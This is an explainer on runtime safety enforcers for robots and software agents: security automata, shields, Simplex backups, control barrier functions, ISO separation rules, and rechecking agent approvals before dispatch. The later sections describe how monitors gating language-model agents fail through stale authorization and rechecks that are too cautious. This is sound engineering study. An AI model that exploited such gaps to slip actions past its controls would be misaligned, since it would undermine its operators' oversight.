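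One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file, since a message could leak the file's contents. The automaton starts in a state called "no file read", where it accepts every step, and moves to "file read" once the program reads a file. That state has no transition for sending a message, so the enforcer terminates the program if it tries to send one.

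Schneider proved that enforcers of this kind can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that nothing bad ever happens. If $\Gamma$ is the set of runs that obey the rule, it is a safety property when

$$\sigma\notin\Gamma\;\Rightarrow\;\exists i\;\forall\tau:\;\sigma[..i]\,\tau\notin\Gamma$$

Here $\sigma$ is a run, $\sigma[..i]$ is its first $i$ steps, and $\tau$ is any continuation. Every run that breaks the rule does so by some definite step, and no continuation can repair the violation. A rule that something good must eventually happen doesn't fit this definition. Once a customer has paid, an automaton can forbid the seller to do anything except provide the service, but the seller can still do nothing. Similarly, an enforcer may guarantee that the arm never moves too fast near a person, but it can't guarantee that the part arrives.

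Even some safety properties can't be enforced by halting a program. One example is a rule that nobody may wait more than ten seconds for a shared resource, because time keeps passing after the program halts. Schneider notes that halting would work if the limit counted program steps instead of seconds. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin et al., 2012) refines the theory by separating actions an enforcer can prevent from those it can only observe. In physical machines, an enforcer can only observe much of what matters, because an arm that is already moving doesn't stop when its program does.

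Schneider also points out that an enforcer whose rule is stricter than necessary still enforces the intended rule, even if it forbids every run. A proof that an enforcer prevents all violations therefore doesn't establish any limit on how many acceptable runs it refuses.

### Dropping, adding and holding back actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, treat the enforcer as an editor of the program's actions. They compare four types with different powers:

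| Type | What it can do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truncation automaton | Halt the program | Ends a program that tries to send a message after reading a file |
| Suppression automaton | Halt it or drop actions | Drops a login without authentication and accepts a later one with it |
| Insertion automaton | Halt it or add actions | Adds the showing of a ticket when a passenger boards a cable car without one |
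| Edit automaton | Halt it, drop actions or add them | Holds back the taking of apples until the payment arrives |

A good enforcer must be sound and transparent. It is sound if the actions it lets out always obey the rule, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys the rule. An enforcer that outputs nothing can be sound, but it is useless, and the transparency requirement excludes it.

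Which properties an enforcer can enforce depends on what counts as keeping the meaning of an obedient run. Under the strict definition, the enforcer must pass each action of such a run before it considers the next. If programs can perform their actions in any order, all four types of enforcer can then enforce exactly the safety properties, so the extra powers add nothing. This is because an enforcer can't undo a change if the rest of the run makes the original actions acceptable.

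Under a looser definition, the output only has to be equivalent to the original run. An edit automaton can then enforce any property of finite runs that a computer can check. It holds back every action until the run so far obeys the rule, then releases them together. In the apple example, the rule requires a customer to pay for as many apples as they take. If the customer takes the apples first, the enforcer withholds that action and releases it along with the payment. If the customer does anything else next, the enforcer issues a warning and aborts the transaction.

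An enforcer can hold back the first half of a sale because nothing outside the system depends on that half alone. Ligatti and colleagues recommend the strict definition when a delay would change what a program does, such as when the program must receive an answer before it can continue. This is usually the case with robot commands. If an enforcer waits two seconds before releasing a command to close the gripper, the part may have moved.

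### Correcting an output without delay

Some systems, such as traffic lights, must produce an output at every moment, so they can neither wait nor halt. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the shield for such systems. A shield receives the system's inputs and proposed outputs, checks them against a formal specification and immediately replaces any output that would violate it. The replacement should differ as little as possible from the original, because the original may serve purposes that the specification leaves out.

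One example is a shield that corrects the output of a traffic light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads may never have green lights at the same time, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. To enforce the last rule, the shield must remember the previous lights. Suppose the farm road has green and the controller proposes green for both roads. The shield could leave the farm road green or turn both lights red, and the faulty output doesn't show which the controller should have chosen. The shield therefore tracks both possibilities until a later output rules one out, because a wrong guess could cause unnecessary corrections later.

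To build a shield, a program solves a game between the system and its environment. In each state $g$, the environment picks an input $i$ and the system answers with an output $o$, which together determine the next state $\delta(g,i,o)$. The calculation starts with the set $W_0$ of all states that don't yet break the rule and repeatedly removes those from which the environment can force trouble:

$$W_{k+1}=\{g\in W_k:\;\forall i\;\exists o\;\;\delta(g,i,o)\in W_k\}$$

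Once no more states drop out, the shield can keep the system safe starting from any state that remains. At runtime, it allows only outputs that lead to one of these states.

This calculation makes a shield act well before a violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge. Suppose a cart moves in whole cells and can change its speed by at most one cell per step. At a speed of three, it must move at least three more cells before it can stop, two in the next step and one in the step after. If three more cells take it over the edge, it can no longer avoid going over, even though its current position is safe.

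Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before or after a learning agent. A shield placed before the agent gives it a list of safe actions, and the agent can pick the one that best serves its task. A shield placed after the agent replaces any unsafe action the agent chooses. Both versions need a model of the environment. The model can be coarse, but it must include everything the real environment might do. A coarser model is easier to compute with, but it may include dangers that don't exist, and the shield will then forbid harmless actions.

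A correction can also leave the planner with an incorrect record of the machine's state. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2016) describes a drone that must leave a restricted zone within two time steps. The planner orders it to stay at waypoint 12, inside the zone, and the shield sends it to waypoint 15 instead. The planner continues as if the drone were still at 12 and orders it to waypoint 13. No direct route leads there from 15, so the shield has to correct this order too, and the corrections can continue endlessly after a single violation.

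Bloem and colleagues designed shields that return to the system's own outputs within a fixed number of steps, but no such shield exists for this mission. Humphrey and colleagues instead propose shields that catch up with the planner's orders whenever those orders make it possible, such as when the planner keeps the drone at one waypoint for several steps.

With real-valued signals, a correction that is logically valid may be physically impossible. *Shield Synthesis for Real* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an engine whose air-fuel error must stay below 0.2 in one mode and below 0.02 in another. An ordinary shield treats the two limits as unrelated yes-or-no conditions, so it may require an error that is below 0.02 but not below 0.2, which is impossible. Wu and colleagues exclude such combinations while building the shield. They also add a preference for smooth corrections,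 since a jump to −0.19 would satisfy the limit of 0.2 but could disrupt the engine.

### Switching to a trusted backup

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a complicated main controller with a simple backup that engineers can verify. A monitor reads the machine's state and the main controller's command. It lets the command through if the backup could still keep the machine safe afterward. Otherwise the backup takes over.

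The main controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*). The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

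Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that obey the constraints now from states in which the machine can go on obeying them. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything, but no brakes can save it. The monitor must test for the latter condition. Suppose a wheeled robot drives at speed $v$ towards a wall at distance $d$, can brake at $b$, and has a monitor that checks it every $\Delta t$ seconds. If the robot keeps its speed until the next check, the remaining distance must still be enough to stop:

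$$d-v\,\Delta t\;\ge\;\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second, brakes at 2 metres per second squared and is checked every 0.1 seconds. It needs 25 centimetres to stop and travels 10 centimetres between checks, so the monitor lets it continue only if it is at least 35 centimetres from the wall. Starting from 50 centimetres, the robot passes the checks at 50 and 40. At 30 centimetres the backup brakes fully, and the robot stops 5 centimetres from the wall.

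Hobbs and colleagues see the independence of the two parts as a major advantage, because engineers can replace the main controller without repeating the safety proof. This suits learned policies, which change often and are hard to verify. The monitor and the backup still have to be right for the machine they protect.

### Allowing a command only if a way out remains

The Simplex monitor needs to know in advance where its backup works. A predictive safety filter searches for an escape each time it receives a command. In the version that Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, designed for learning controllers, the filter solves this problem at every step:

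$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\;\|u_L-u_0\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\;\;x_i\in\mathbb{X},\;\;u_i\in\mathbb{U},\;\;x_N\in\mathcal{S}$$

The proposed command is $u_L$, and $f$ is the filter's model of the machine. The filter searches for sequences of $N$ commands that keep the machine within its limits on states ($\mathbb{X}$) and commands ($\mathbb{U}$) and bring it to a set $\mathcal{S}$, where a known controller can keep it safe indefinitely, for example by holding it still. Among these, it picks a sequence whose first command is as close as possible to $u_L$. If $u_L$ can start such a sequence, it goes through unchanged.

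The filter sends only the first command and saves the rest as a backup. At the next step, it searches again. If it finds no new escape route, it continues along the previous one, which was safe when the filter found it. Once that route ends, the known controller takes over. If the model is perfect and the machine starts with an escape route, it therefore always has a safe command available.

A predictive filter can intervene more gently than a backup controller. When the robot in the earlier example is 30 centimetres from the wall, the Simplex backup brakes at the full 2 metres per second squared. With the same 0.1-second steps, the filter would brake at only about 0.95 metres per second squared during the first step, because full braking afterwards could still stop the robot before it touches the wall.

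Because models are imperfect, Wabersich and Zeilinger also give a version that surrounds the predicted path with a safety margin. This margin is a tube that widens with time and contains the true path with a chosen probability, and the whole tube must respect the limits. They demonstrated the method on a simulated pendulum. In a later paper, *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), they warn that even minor deviations from the assumptions can make such a filter fail. A small unexpected push can leave the machine in a state where the search has no solution. They therefore add a second search that penalizes breaking the limits but allows it. This search always has a solution, and it steers the machine back to where the original filter works.

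Reachability methods calculate sets of states instead of a single escape route. One approach finds every state from which some allowed control can keep the machine safe forever. This is done before the machine runs, so at runtime the enforcer only has to look up the current state in a table, but the table can be too large. With 100 values each for distance and speed, the wall example needs 10,000 entries. A seven-jointed arm has seven angles and seven speeds, so the same resolution would require $10^{28}$. Another approach runs while the machine is moving. It calculates all the states the machine might reach in the next moments given bounded errors, and blocks the command if any of them is a collision. Hobbs and colleagues note that this has only recently become fast enough for anything but simple systems.

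### Slowing down near the limit

A control barrier function limits how quickly a machine may approach a boundary. Let $h(x)$ be positive in safe states, zero on the boundary and negative beyond it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. Under mild conditions, a machine that starts in the safe set stays there exactly when $h$ is not decreasing at the boundary. A filter that checked only at the boundary would let a robot drive at full speed until it touched the wall. The modern condition applies everywhere:

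$$\dot h(x,u)\;\ge\;-\alpha\big(h(x)\big)$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under command $u$, and $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The machine may approach the boundary quickly while it is far away but must slow down as it gets closer. Of the commands that satisfy this condition, the filter sends the one nearest to the planned command. In many machines the command enters the equations of motion linearly, so a computer can find the nearest safe command in time at every step.

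A robot 50 centimetres from a wall shows how much time this can cost. Assume for now that it can change speed instantly. Take its distance $d$ from the wall as $h$, so that $\dot h=-v$ when it approaches at speed $v$. For $\alpha$, take the linear function $\alpha(h)=a\,h$, which *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) also uses. The condition becomes

$$v\;\le\;a\,d$$

The filter limits the robot's approach speed to $a$ times its distance. Suppose the robot starts 50 centimetres away and plans to drive at 1 metre per second until it is 5 centimetres away. Without the filter, this takes 0.45 seconds. With $a=1$ per second, the filter halves the robot's speed at the start and keeps lowering it. The distance after $t$ seconds is $0.5\,e^{-t}$ metres, which reaches 0.05 metres when $t=\ln 10$, or about 2.3 seconds. The robot still reaches its target without crashing, but if the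 task had a one-second deadline, the real robot would miss it even though the plan met it in simulation.

The delay depends on the designer's choice of $a$. When the robot slows along the line $v=a\,d$, it brakes at $a\,v$, so a larger $a$ requires stronger brakes:

| $a$ (per second) | The filter begins to limit speed at | Time to reach 5 cm | Hardest braking along the curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
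| 1 | The start | 2.30 s | 0.5 m/s² |
| 2 | 50 cm | 1.15 s | 2 m/s² |
| 4 | 25 cm | 0.65 s | 4 m/s² |
| 10 | 10 cm | 0.47 s | 10 m/s² |

If the robot's brakes can deliver only 2 metres per second squared, $a$ can't safely exceed 2 at this speed, and the robot still misses the deadline by 0.15 seconds. It misses because the line $v=a\,d$ requires hard braking at the start and hardly any near the wall. With the same brakes, the limit $\alpha(d)=\sqrt{2bd}$ always lets the robot go as fast as the brakes can still handle. The robot then drives at full speed until it is 25 centimetres from the wall and reaches 5 centimetres after about 0.53 seconds, which meets the deadline.

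Ames and colleagues prove that, under reasonable assumptions, if any controller can keep a closed and bounded set safe, then some $\alpha$ satisfies the condition within that set. They therefore describe the approach as minimally restrictive. But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable $\alpha$ exists, and choosing a conservative one makes the robot slow.

The method tolerates small errors better than a check at the boundary alone. Let $h$ be the distance to a line 10 centimetres in front of the wall. If a bump pushes the robot 2 centimetres past the line, $h$ is negative, and with $a=1$ the condition requires the robot to back away at 2 centimetres per second or more. An older form of barrier function, in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016), is defined only inside the safe set, so it imposes no such requirement once the robot is outside.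 Under a persistent disturbance, the machine may leave the safe set but stays within a larger one, according to *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016). For example, if the wheels always turn 2 centimetres per second faster than commanded, the robot can end up to 2 centimetres past the line with $a=1$, so the line should be at least that far from the wall.

### Checking that the model still holds

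Each of these forward-looking methods relies on a model, and the machine may stop behaving as the model predicts. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) addresses this problem, starting with a model of the machine and its controller that engineers have proved safe. A theorem prover uses the model to derive a formula relating two successive measured states. At runtime, a monitor puts the actual measurements into the formula to test whether the model allows the change from one state to the next.

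Suppose the safety proof assumes that braking slows the robot by at least 2 metres per second squared. During 0.1 seconds of braking, its speed should fall from 1 metre per second to 0.8 or less. If the sensors show 0.9, the robot has braked less than the proof assumes, so the proof no longer applies, even though the robot hasn't hit anything. PLANEX made a logical version of this check when it tested whether Shakey's actions had produced the expected results.

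A second monitor checks that each command is one the proven controller could have issued, so that an unverified controller can run in its place. If either check fails, the system switches to a fail-safe action. Because a deviation can be detected only after it has happened, Mitsch and Platzer also derive monitors that allow for bounded disturbances, so that the fail-safe action starts early enough to work.

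Sensor noise limits how small a deviation the monitor can detect. If each speed reading may be off by 0.05 metres per second, a true drop of 0.2 can look like a drop of 0.1. The monitor must then accept the suspicious reading, at least until more measurements arrive. A tighter tolerance would detect weak brakes sooner but would also stop robots whose brakes work properly.

### What the guarantees assume

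*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) stresses that a formal guarantee applies to the model, not to the actual system. The Simplex robot's monitor, for example, assumes braking of 2 metres per second squared and hands over to the backup 30 centimetres from the wall. If a slippery floor reduces the braking to 1.5, the robot needs 33 centimetres to stop and hits the wall at about 0.3 metres per second.

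An error bound can restore the guarantee. If the monitor uses the worst case of 1.5, the backup brakes at 40 centimetres, and the robot stops in time on any floor within the bound. On a dry floor, however, it stops 15 centimetres from the wall, short of its target of 5. The guarantee also depends on the bound being correct, so a monitor that allows for 1.5 gives no protection on ice.

The enforcer also needs an accurate measurement of the machine's state. If the distance sensor reads 10 centimetres too high, then on a dry floor the backup brakes when the robot is actually 20 centimetres from the wall, and the robot hits the wall at about 0.45 metres per second. The test and the brakes worked as designed, but the test used the wrong distance.

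If the planner uses the same sensor, the filter can't be relied on to catch this mistake, because both place the wall too far away. Suppose a camera misses a person in one of every 1,000 situations. If the planner and the filter have separate cameras and the misses are independent, both miss the person once in a million situations, compared with once in 1,000 if they share a camera. Even separate cameras may fail together in fog. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a related risk when one neural network both predicts the future and evaluates the robot's behaviour. Shared data and internal representations can make both functions fail at once.

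Another assumption is that a safe fallback exists and the enforcer can carry it out. Stopping is usually safe for a robot arm on a bench but not for an aircraft in flight. Ligatti and colleagues note that a software enforcer can't insert an action that requires a password it doesn't have.

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a vehicle whose fallback made a steering problem worse. The vehicle had to make a tight turn into traffic while facing a concrete barrier. To protect the steering mechanism, one component limited how fast the steering could turn at low speed, so the vehicle drifted off its planned path towards the barrier. The safety system then slowed it down, which tightened the steering limit further. The vehicle could end up stuttering in the middle of the intersection. The problem was traced to badly chosen parameters for the planned paths, rather than to the design of any single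 component.

The enforcer must also observe every relevant action, and the program must not be able to tamper with the enforcer. Schneider's rule against sending messages works only if the definition of "send" covers every way for a message to leave the computer. If the definition omits one, the program can leak the file that way even if the automaton works correctly.

The rules may also conflict. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues note that one of Singapore's driving handbooks advises leaving a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle, while another forbids crossing a solid double white line. On a narrow road with such a line, a car can't pass a badly parked vehicle without breaking one of these rules. An enforcer that applies both strictly will keep the car waiting until someone moves the parked vehicle. To let the car pass, the designer has to decide beforehand which rule it may break.

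## Why would an enforcer refuse a plan that the simulator accepted?

When an enforcer stops a plan that worked in simulation, the plan may have been bad, the simulator incomplete or the enforcer too cautious. To find out which, an engineer needs to know why the two results differ. The enforcer may use a different estimate of the state, or test the plan against the worst case where the simulator used the expected one. It may apply rules that the simulator lacks, or check safety without regard to the goal. It may also check the plan later, after something has changed.

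### A different estimate of the state

Suppose a driverless cart brings parts to the robot arm and passes within 80 centimetres of it. In the simulator, the cart is a known machine on a known route, so the arm keeps working. On the real bench, a laser scanner detects only that something is close, and the arm stops. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues, 2021) explains that the sensor systems on the market can hardly tell people from machines, so a robot slows down or stops for a cart as it would for a person. The paper suggests using thermal cameras to tell them apart and allowing a shorter safety distance for machines. In its tests, the cameras could detect a person up to four metres away.

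The plan was sound in this case. The simulator was incomplete because it used the cart's identity, which the real scanner can't supply. The stop was a false refusal if the rule protects only people, and a correct one if the rule covers anything that comes close.

The enforcer can also have better information than the simulator. If the scanner detects a worker who was missing from the simulation, the plan was bad for that bench and the enforcer was right to stop it. An engineer can check which was right by comparing the enforcer's log with an independent record, such as a video of the bench.

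### The worst case instead of the expected one

Suppose a worker stands beside the arm's route. In the simulation, the worker stands still and the arm passes half a metre away at 1 metre per second without touching anyone. But the enforcer has to allow for the worker suddenly walking towards the arm.

Engineers call this kind of rule speed and separation monitoring. It comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share their workspace with people. In 2025 ISO merged the specification into ISO 10218-2, its standard for installing industrial robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the requirement is now in clause 5.14.5. The distance formulas moved from clause 5.5.4 of the specification to Annex L, which is binding.

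The robot must keep far enough away to stop before contact, even if the person keeps approaching. If it brakes at a constant rate, the required distance is

$$S_p=v_h\left(T_r+\frac{v_r}{a}\right)+v_rT_r+\frac{v_r^2}{2a}+C$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed, $v_r$ the robot's speed towards the person, $T_r$ the reaction time of the safety system and $a$ the robot's deceleration. $C$ combines the margins for errors in the measured positions and for how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) uses this form with a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, the worst case specified in another standard, ISO 13855.

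Suppose the safety system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the arm needs another 0.3 seconds to stop from 1 metre per second, and the margins total 0.1 metres. The arm then decelerates at 3.33 metres per second squared.

| | Arm at 1.0 m/s | Arm at 0.25 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to react and stop | 0.4 s | 0.175 s |
| Distance the person walks | 0.64 m | 0.28 m |
| Distance the arm moves before braking | 0.10 m | 0.025 m |
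| Distance the arm moves while braking | 0.15 m | 0.01 m |
| Margins | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Required distance | 0.99 m | 0.41 m |

The path that clears the worker by 0.5 metres is free of collisions in simulation, but the real arm must stop once the gap falls below 0.99 metres. The same path is acceptable at 0.25 metres per second, the upper limit for reduced speed in ISO 10218-2.

The arm doesn't have to go quite that slowly. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) rearranges the formula to give the highest permitted speed for a measured distance $S$:

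$$v_{\max}=\sqrt{v_h^2+(aT_r)^2+2a(S-C)}-aT_r-v_h$$

For a gap of 0.5 metres, the formula gives a speed of about 0.38 metres per second. If the part of the route near the worker is a metre long, the arm takes 2.7 seconds to cover it instead of one. A planner with access to the formula could have kept the route and changed only the speed.

The plan therefore broke the rule, and the simulator was incomplete because it tested only one expected run. It is harder to judge whether the rule is too cautious. The allowance for the worker walking accounts for 0.64 of the 0.99 metres. If the worker were certain to stand still, 0.35 metres would be enough and the original plan would pass. Himmelsbach and colleagues note that the specification allows an enforcer to calculate the distance from actual speeds instead of the worst case. But a worker who is standing still may start walking before the arm stops.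 If that happens once in ten thousand passes, a thousand harmless passes wouldn't show how often it occurs.

Unnecessary stops are easier to count. Bajrami and colleagues found that protective areas sized for the worst case often extend into places where people walk past without intending to use the robot, and that each crossing stops it. Their system records where people walk over several shifts, replays those walks against protective areas of different sizes, and counts the stops each size would have caused. In one working factory cell, they reduced the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres while still meeting the separation requirement. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells they studied, though they call their figures indicative because the sample is so small.

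A smaller protective area doesn't always help, because the robot must then brake harder or move more slowly. For the arm above, reducing the distance from 0.99 to 0.8 metres lowers the top speed to 0.78 metres per second. Suppose the arm is always moving at top speed, each stop loses ten seconds, and nobody enters the smaller area. The change would then save time only if people crossed the larger area more than about 80 times an hour.

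### Rules that the simulator lacks

A simulator may predict what a software command will do without representing who may give it, just as a simulator of a physical machine may omit the virtual walls and current caps described earlier. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a junior employee at an insurance company who has a software account that can commit the company to insuring a property worth $8.2 million. Company policy requires a senior colleague to approve cover of that size. A simulator that models only the software would show the contract going through, but an enforcer with the company's rules would refuse it.

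Here the plan fell short of the company's standards, and the simulator was incomplete. The enforcer was only as strict as the company policy it applied. Engineers can recognise this cause because the same refusal recurs whenever the plan runs under the same conditions.

### Safety without credit for reaching the goal

A simulator can contain every rule and still recommend a plan that the enforcer blocks, because a good result can outweigh a violation in its score. Suppose a fast route delivers the part in 98% of simulated runs, but in 2% of runs the arm enters an area that is off limits while the worker is there. A slower route delivers in 90% of runs and never enters the area. If each delivery adds one point and each entry subtracts one, the fast route scores 0.96 and the slow one 0.90, so the planner chooses the fast one.

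On the bench, the enforcer blocks every attempted entry, no matter how many deliveries the route would achieve. The error was in the scoring, which gave a forbidden action only a small penalty. The simulator's physics was right and its record of the runs already contained the entries, so the engineers would have found the problem before execution if they had counted safe successes separately.

An enforcer that ignores the goal can also be too cautious. Schneider noted that an enforcer that forbids every run still enforces its rule. *Matoi* (2026), a paper on permissions for software agents, makes the same point about bounds on what an action might cause: "A trivial bound can be sound and still refuse almost everything."

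### A check at a later time

The simulator and enforcer can apply identical rules to accurate information and still disagree if the facts change between the two checks. Gao and colleagues point out that a robot and its surroundings keep changing while the robot senses and computes, so a suitable target can be out of date before the robot acts on it.

*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) describes a software team that has spent 9 of its 10 credits for the day when two agents each ask to transfer one credit. Each request passes, since 9 plus 1 is within the limit, but if both transfers go ahead, the team will have spent 11. Peng and Wu call this stale authorization, meaning that a system acts on a permission after the facts behind it have changed. An enforcer that checks again just before the second transfer will correctly refuse it, although the earlier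 approval was also correct when it was given. The simulator's only gap was that it didn't predict the other agent's transfer.

In *AIvilization v0*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how far agents got through approved plans in a much busier setting, a virtual society where agents controlled by language models study, work, make goods and trade. Before an agent acts, a simulator runs its planned actions forward from the state the agent has just observed. The simulator applies the same feasibility checks as the platform that runs the society, and repairs the plan where a check fails, for example by adding a meal or a missing purchase. At execution, the platform checks again and rejects any action that would leave the agent with negative energy, money or stock.

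In the market, the simulator and the platform use the same pricing formula and the same rule, but they can give different results for the same purchase if another agent trades between the two checks. For each good, the platform keeps a pool of goods and a pool of coins, and prices every trade so that the product of the two amounts stays constant. Suppose the pools hold 100 units and 1,000 coins. Ten units then cost $100{,}000/90-1{,}000$, or about 111 coins, so a purchase by an agent with 115 coins passes the simulator. If another agent buys ten units before the purchase executes, the next ten cost $100{,}000/80-1{,}111$, or about 139 coins, and the platform rejects the purchase.

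Fan and colleagues audited 10,149 planning episodes across four tasks. Repair usually made the plans longer because the simulator inserted steps that the planner had left out.

| Task | Episodes | Median length after repair, relative to the original | Approved actions completed | Lists with the rest discarded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Try many different actions | 4,742 | 1.6 times | 73.7% | 18.0% |
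| Build wealth and education | 2,417 | 2.5 times | 65.8% | 34.6% |
| Make advanced goods while staying healthy | 1,953 | 3.1 times | 47.0% | 64.7% |
| Make computer chips efficiently | 1,037 | 5.6 times | 36.6% | 94.2% |

The fourth column gives the share of approved actions that the agent completed before the first correction at runtime or the next planning point. It isn't a success rate, and subtracting it from 100% doesn't give a refusal rate. If the platform rejects the third of ten actions and the agent discards the rest, the score is 20%, although the platform rejected only one of the three actions it checked. The other seven might have been fine. A new plan also ends the count, and agents can replan for reasons other than a rejection, such as an unexpected opportunity. Fan and colleagues describe the rates of discarding and replanning as measures of "downstream correction pressure,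 not simulator rejection".

The result is still surprising because AIvilization is itself software, with no friction to estimate or camera images to misread, and the simulator applies the platform's own checks. Fan and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to changes in the shared world after planning. Some may also come from chance events, since the platform makes agents fall ill at random, and the audit doesn't separate the two causes. The percentages don't apply to robots, which also face errors in their physical models. A rejected action in AIvilization also uses no time or resources, whereas a robot arm that stops halfway through a task is still holding the part.

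### Small chances of refusal add up

The tasks in which repair lengthened the lists most were also those in which agents completed the smallest share of approved actions. Harder tasks may explain both, but a longer plan also gives the enforcer more opportunities to refuse. If it refuses each step with probability $q$, and the refusals are independent, the chance that a plan of $n$ steps finishes untouched is

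$$P=(1-q)^n$$

| Steps in the plan | 0.2% refused per step | 0.5% refused per step | 2% refused per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 98% | 95% | 82% |
| 50 | 90% | 78% | 36% |
| 100 | 82% | 61% | 13% |

If each step has a 2% chance of being refused, only 36% of 50-step plans finish without a refusal. If the rest end at their first refusal, the agent completes an average of 31 of the 50 steps across all plans, or 62%. An enforcer that refuses very few of the actions it checks can therefore still produce a figure like those in the AIvilization audit.

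The refusal rates of separate rules add up in the same way. If an enforcer applies ten independent rules that each block 0.2% of steps, it refuses about 2% of steps overall. An engineer who tests the rules one at a time may find each acceptable and be surprised by their combined effect on a long task.

Refusals are often not independent, because they share a cause. Suppose a worker stands near the arm in one run out of ten, and the enforcer refuses 20% of steps in those runs and none in the others. The average is still 2%, but about 90% of 50-step plans now finish without a refusal. Engineers therefore need to know how refusals are distributed across runs, as well as the average rate. A plan can also succeed despite a refusal, if the arm only slows down or the planner finds another way.

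### Tying an approval to the facts behind it

Long plans and slow approvals leave more time for the facts to change. Bhadane and colleagues propose attaching each approval to the facts it relied on and checking those facts again at dispatch, when the system sends the command to be carried out.

In the paper's main example, an agent may approve insurance claims below $5,000 without a senior review. It approves one for $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval was valid when the agent gave it, but it no longer covers the case.

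Their controller separates an approval from an allowance, which is the permission to act on it now. When the controller grants an allowance, it stores every fact and rule used in the decision, including the amount, the evidence, the approver's authority and the version of the company policy. It also logs new events. If an event changes any stored item, the allowance lapses and the controller decides again. Otherwise, the allowance stays in place. For the $7,200 claim, the controller holds the payment and requests a senior review.

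Checking the amount at dispatch would also have caught this case, but the stored record covers changes in evidence or authority too, and it identifies the approval the payment relies on. If a third estimate brought the claim back to $4,800, the old allowance would still be void, because the log records that the facts changed after the decision.

The controller must also prevent a relevant change from happening between the final check and the dispatch. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested ways of protecting changes to a database while another program altered the same data. When they forced the other program's change into the gap between a separate check and the write, 45.5% of the tests ended in an unsafe write, the same as with no check at all. The protections that prevented unsafe writes combined the check and the write in a single database operation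 or transaction.

*HGC* (2026) describes a similar recheck of authority and approval just before sending, and adds that each permission can be used to send a request only once. None of these designs can help after the request is sent. *Matoi* notes, from a trial with the code-hosting service GitHub, that withdrawing a permission locally can't recall a request already sent.

Bhadane and colleagues tested their controller on 42 scripted cases. In 15 of them, an approval became invalid after it was given. The controller held 14 of the affected actions before dispatch. In the remaining case, the facts changed after a valid dispatch but before the action took effect, so the system had to compensate for the result. A comparison system that never rechecked let all 15 through. The controller made more work for people, sending 14 of 43 proposed actions to a human reviewer, while the comparison system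 sent 5. The controller also unnecessarily held one of 15 faultless cases, in which an amount had changed but stayed within the approver's limit.

These results show that the controller follows its specification, but they give little evidence of how often it would help a real company. Bhadane and colleagues wrote the cases and the rules themselves, and they chose a comparison system that could not recheck anything. They acknowledge that an ordinary rule check at dispatch could detect many of the same changes. Their guarantee also assumes that every important action passes through the controller and that every relevant event reaches the log in time.

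Peng and Wu also mention reserving what the approval depends on. In their example, the system would set one credit aside while the first transfer waits for approval, so the second agent couldn't spend it. This avoids a late refusal of the first transfer, but the credit stays out of use even if the reviewer eventually says no.

### Which changes should cancel an approval?

A recheck that reacts to every change will refuse many harmless actions. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a saved copy of some data that has passed validation, which an agent wants to make the official version. The database record has a version number that goes up whenever anyone edits it. They compared three checks:

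| | Block after any change in the system | Block if the record's version changed | Test the safety conditions again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The copy fails validation | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| An audit entry updates the record | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| A monitoring note appears elsewhere | Blocks | Allows | Allows |
| Share of all harmless changes blocked | 100% | 80% | 0% |

The last row covers 1,600 scripted cases per check, drawn from sixteen kinds of operation such as restarting jobs and granting access. All three checks prevented every unsafe write under the conditions that Zheng and colleagues declared in advance. The 80% depends on their mix of changes, because the version check blocks after any change to the record, and a real system could have a very different mix. But the comparison shows that a recheck can correctly detect whether something changed and still be far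 too cautious.

The version check's reliability also depends on where the version number comes from. When Zheng and colleagues used the number that the language model wrote in its request, unsafe writes got through in 4.9% of decisions. Models sometimes wrote a different number from the one they had been shown, and the check passed if the record had meanwhile reached that number. When the system used its own log of what the agent had read, no unsafe writes got through.

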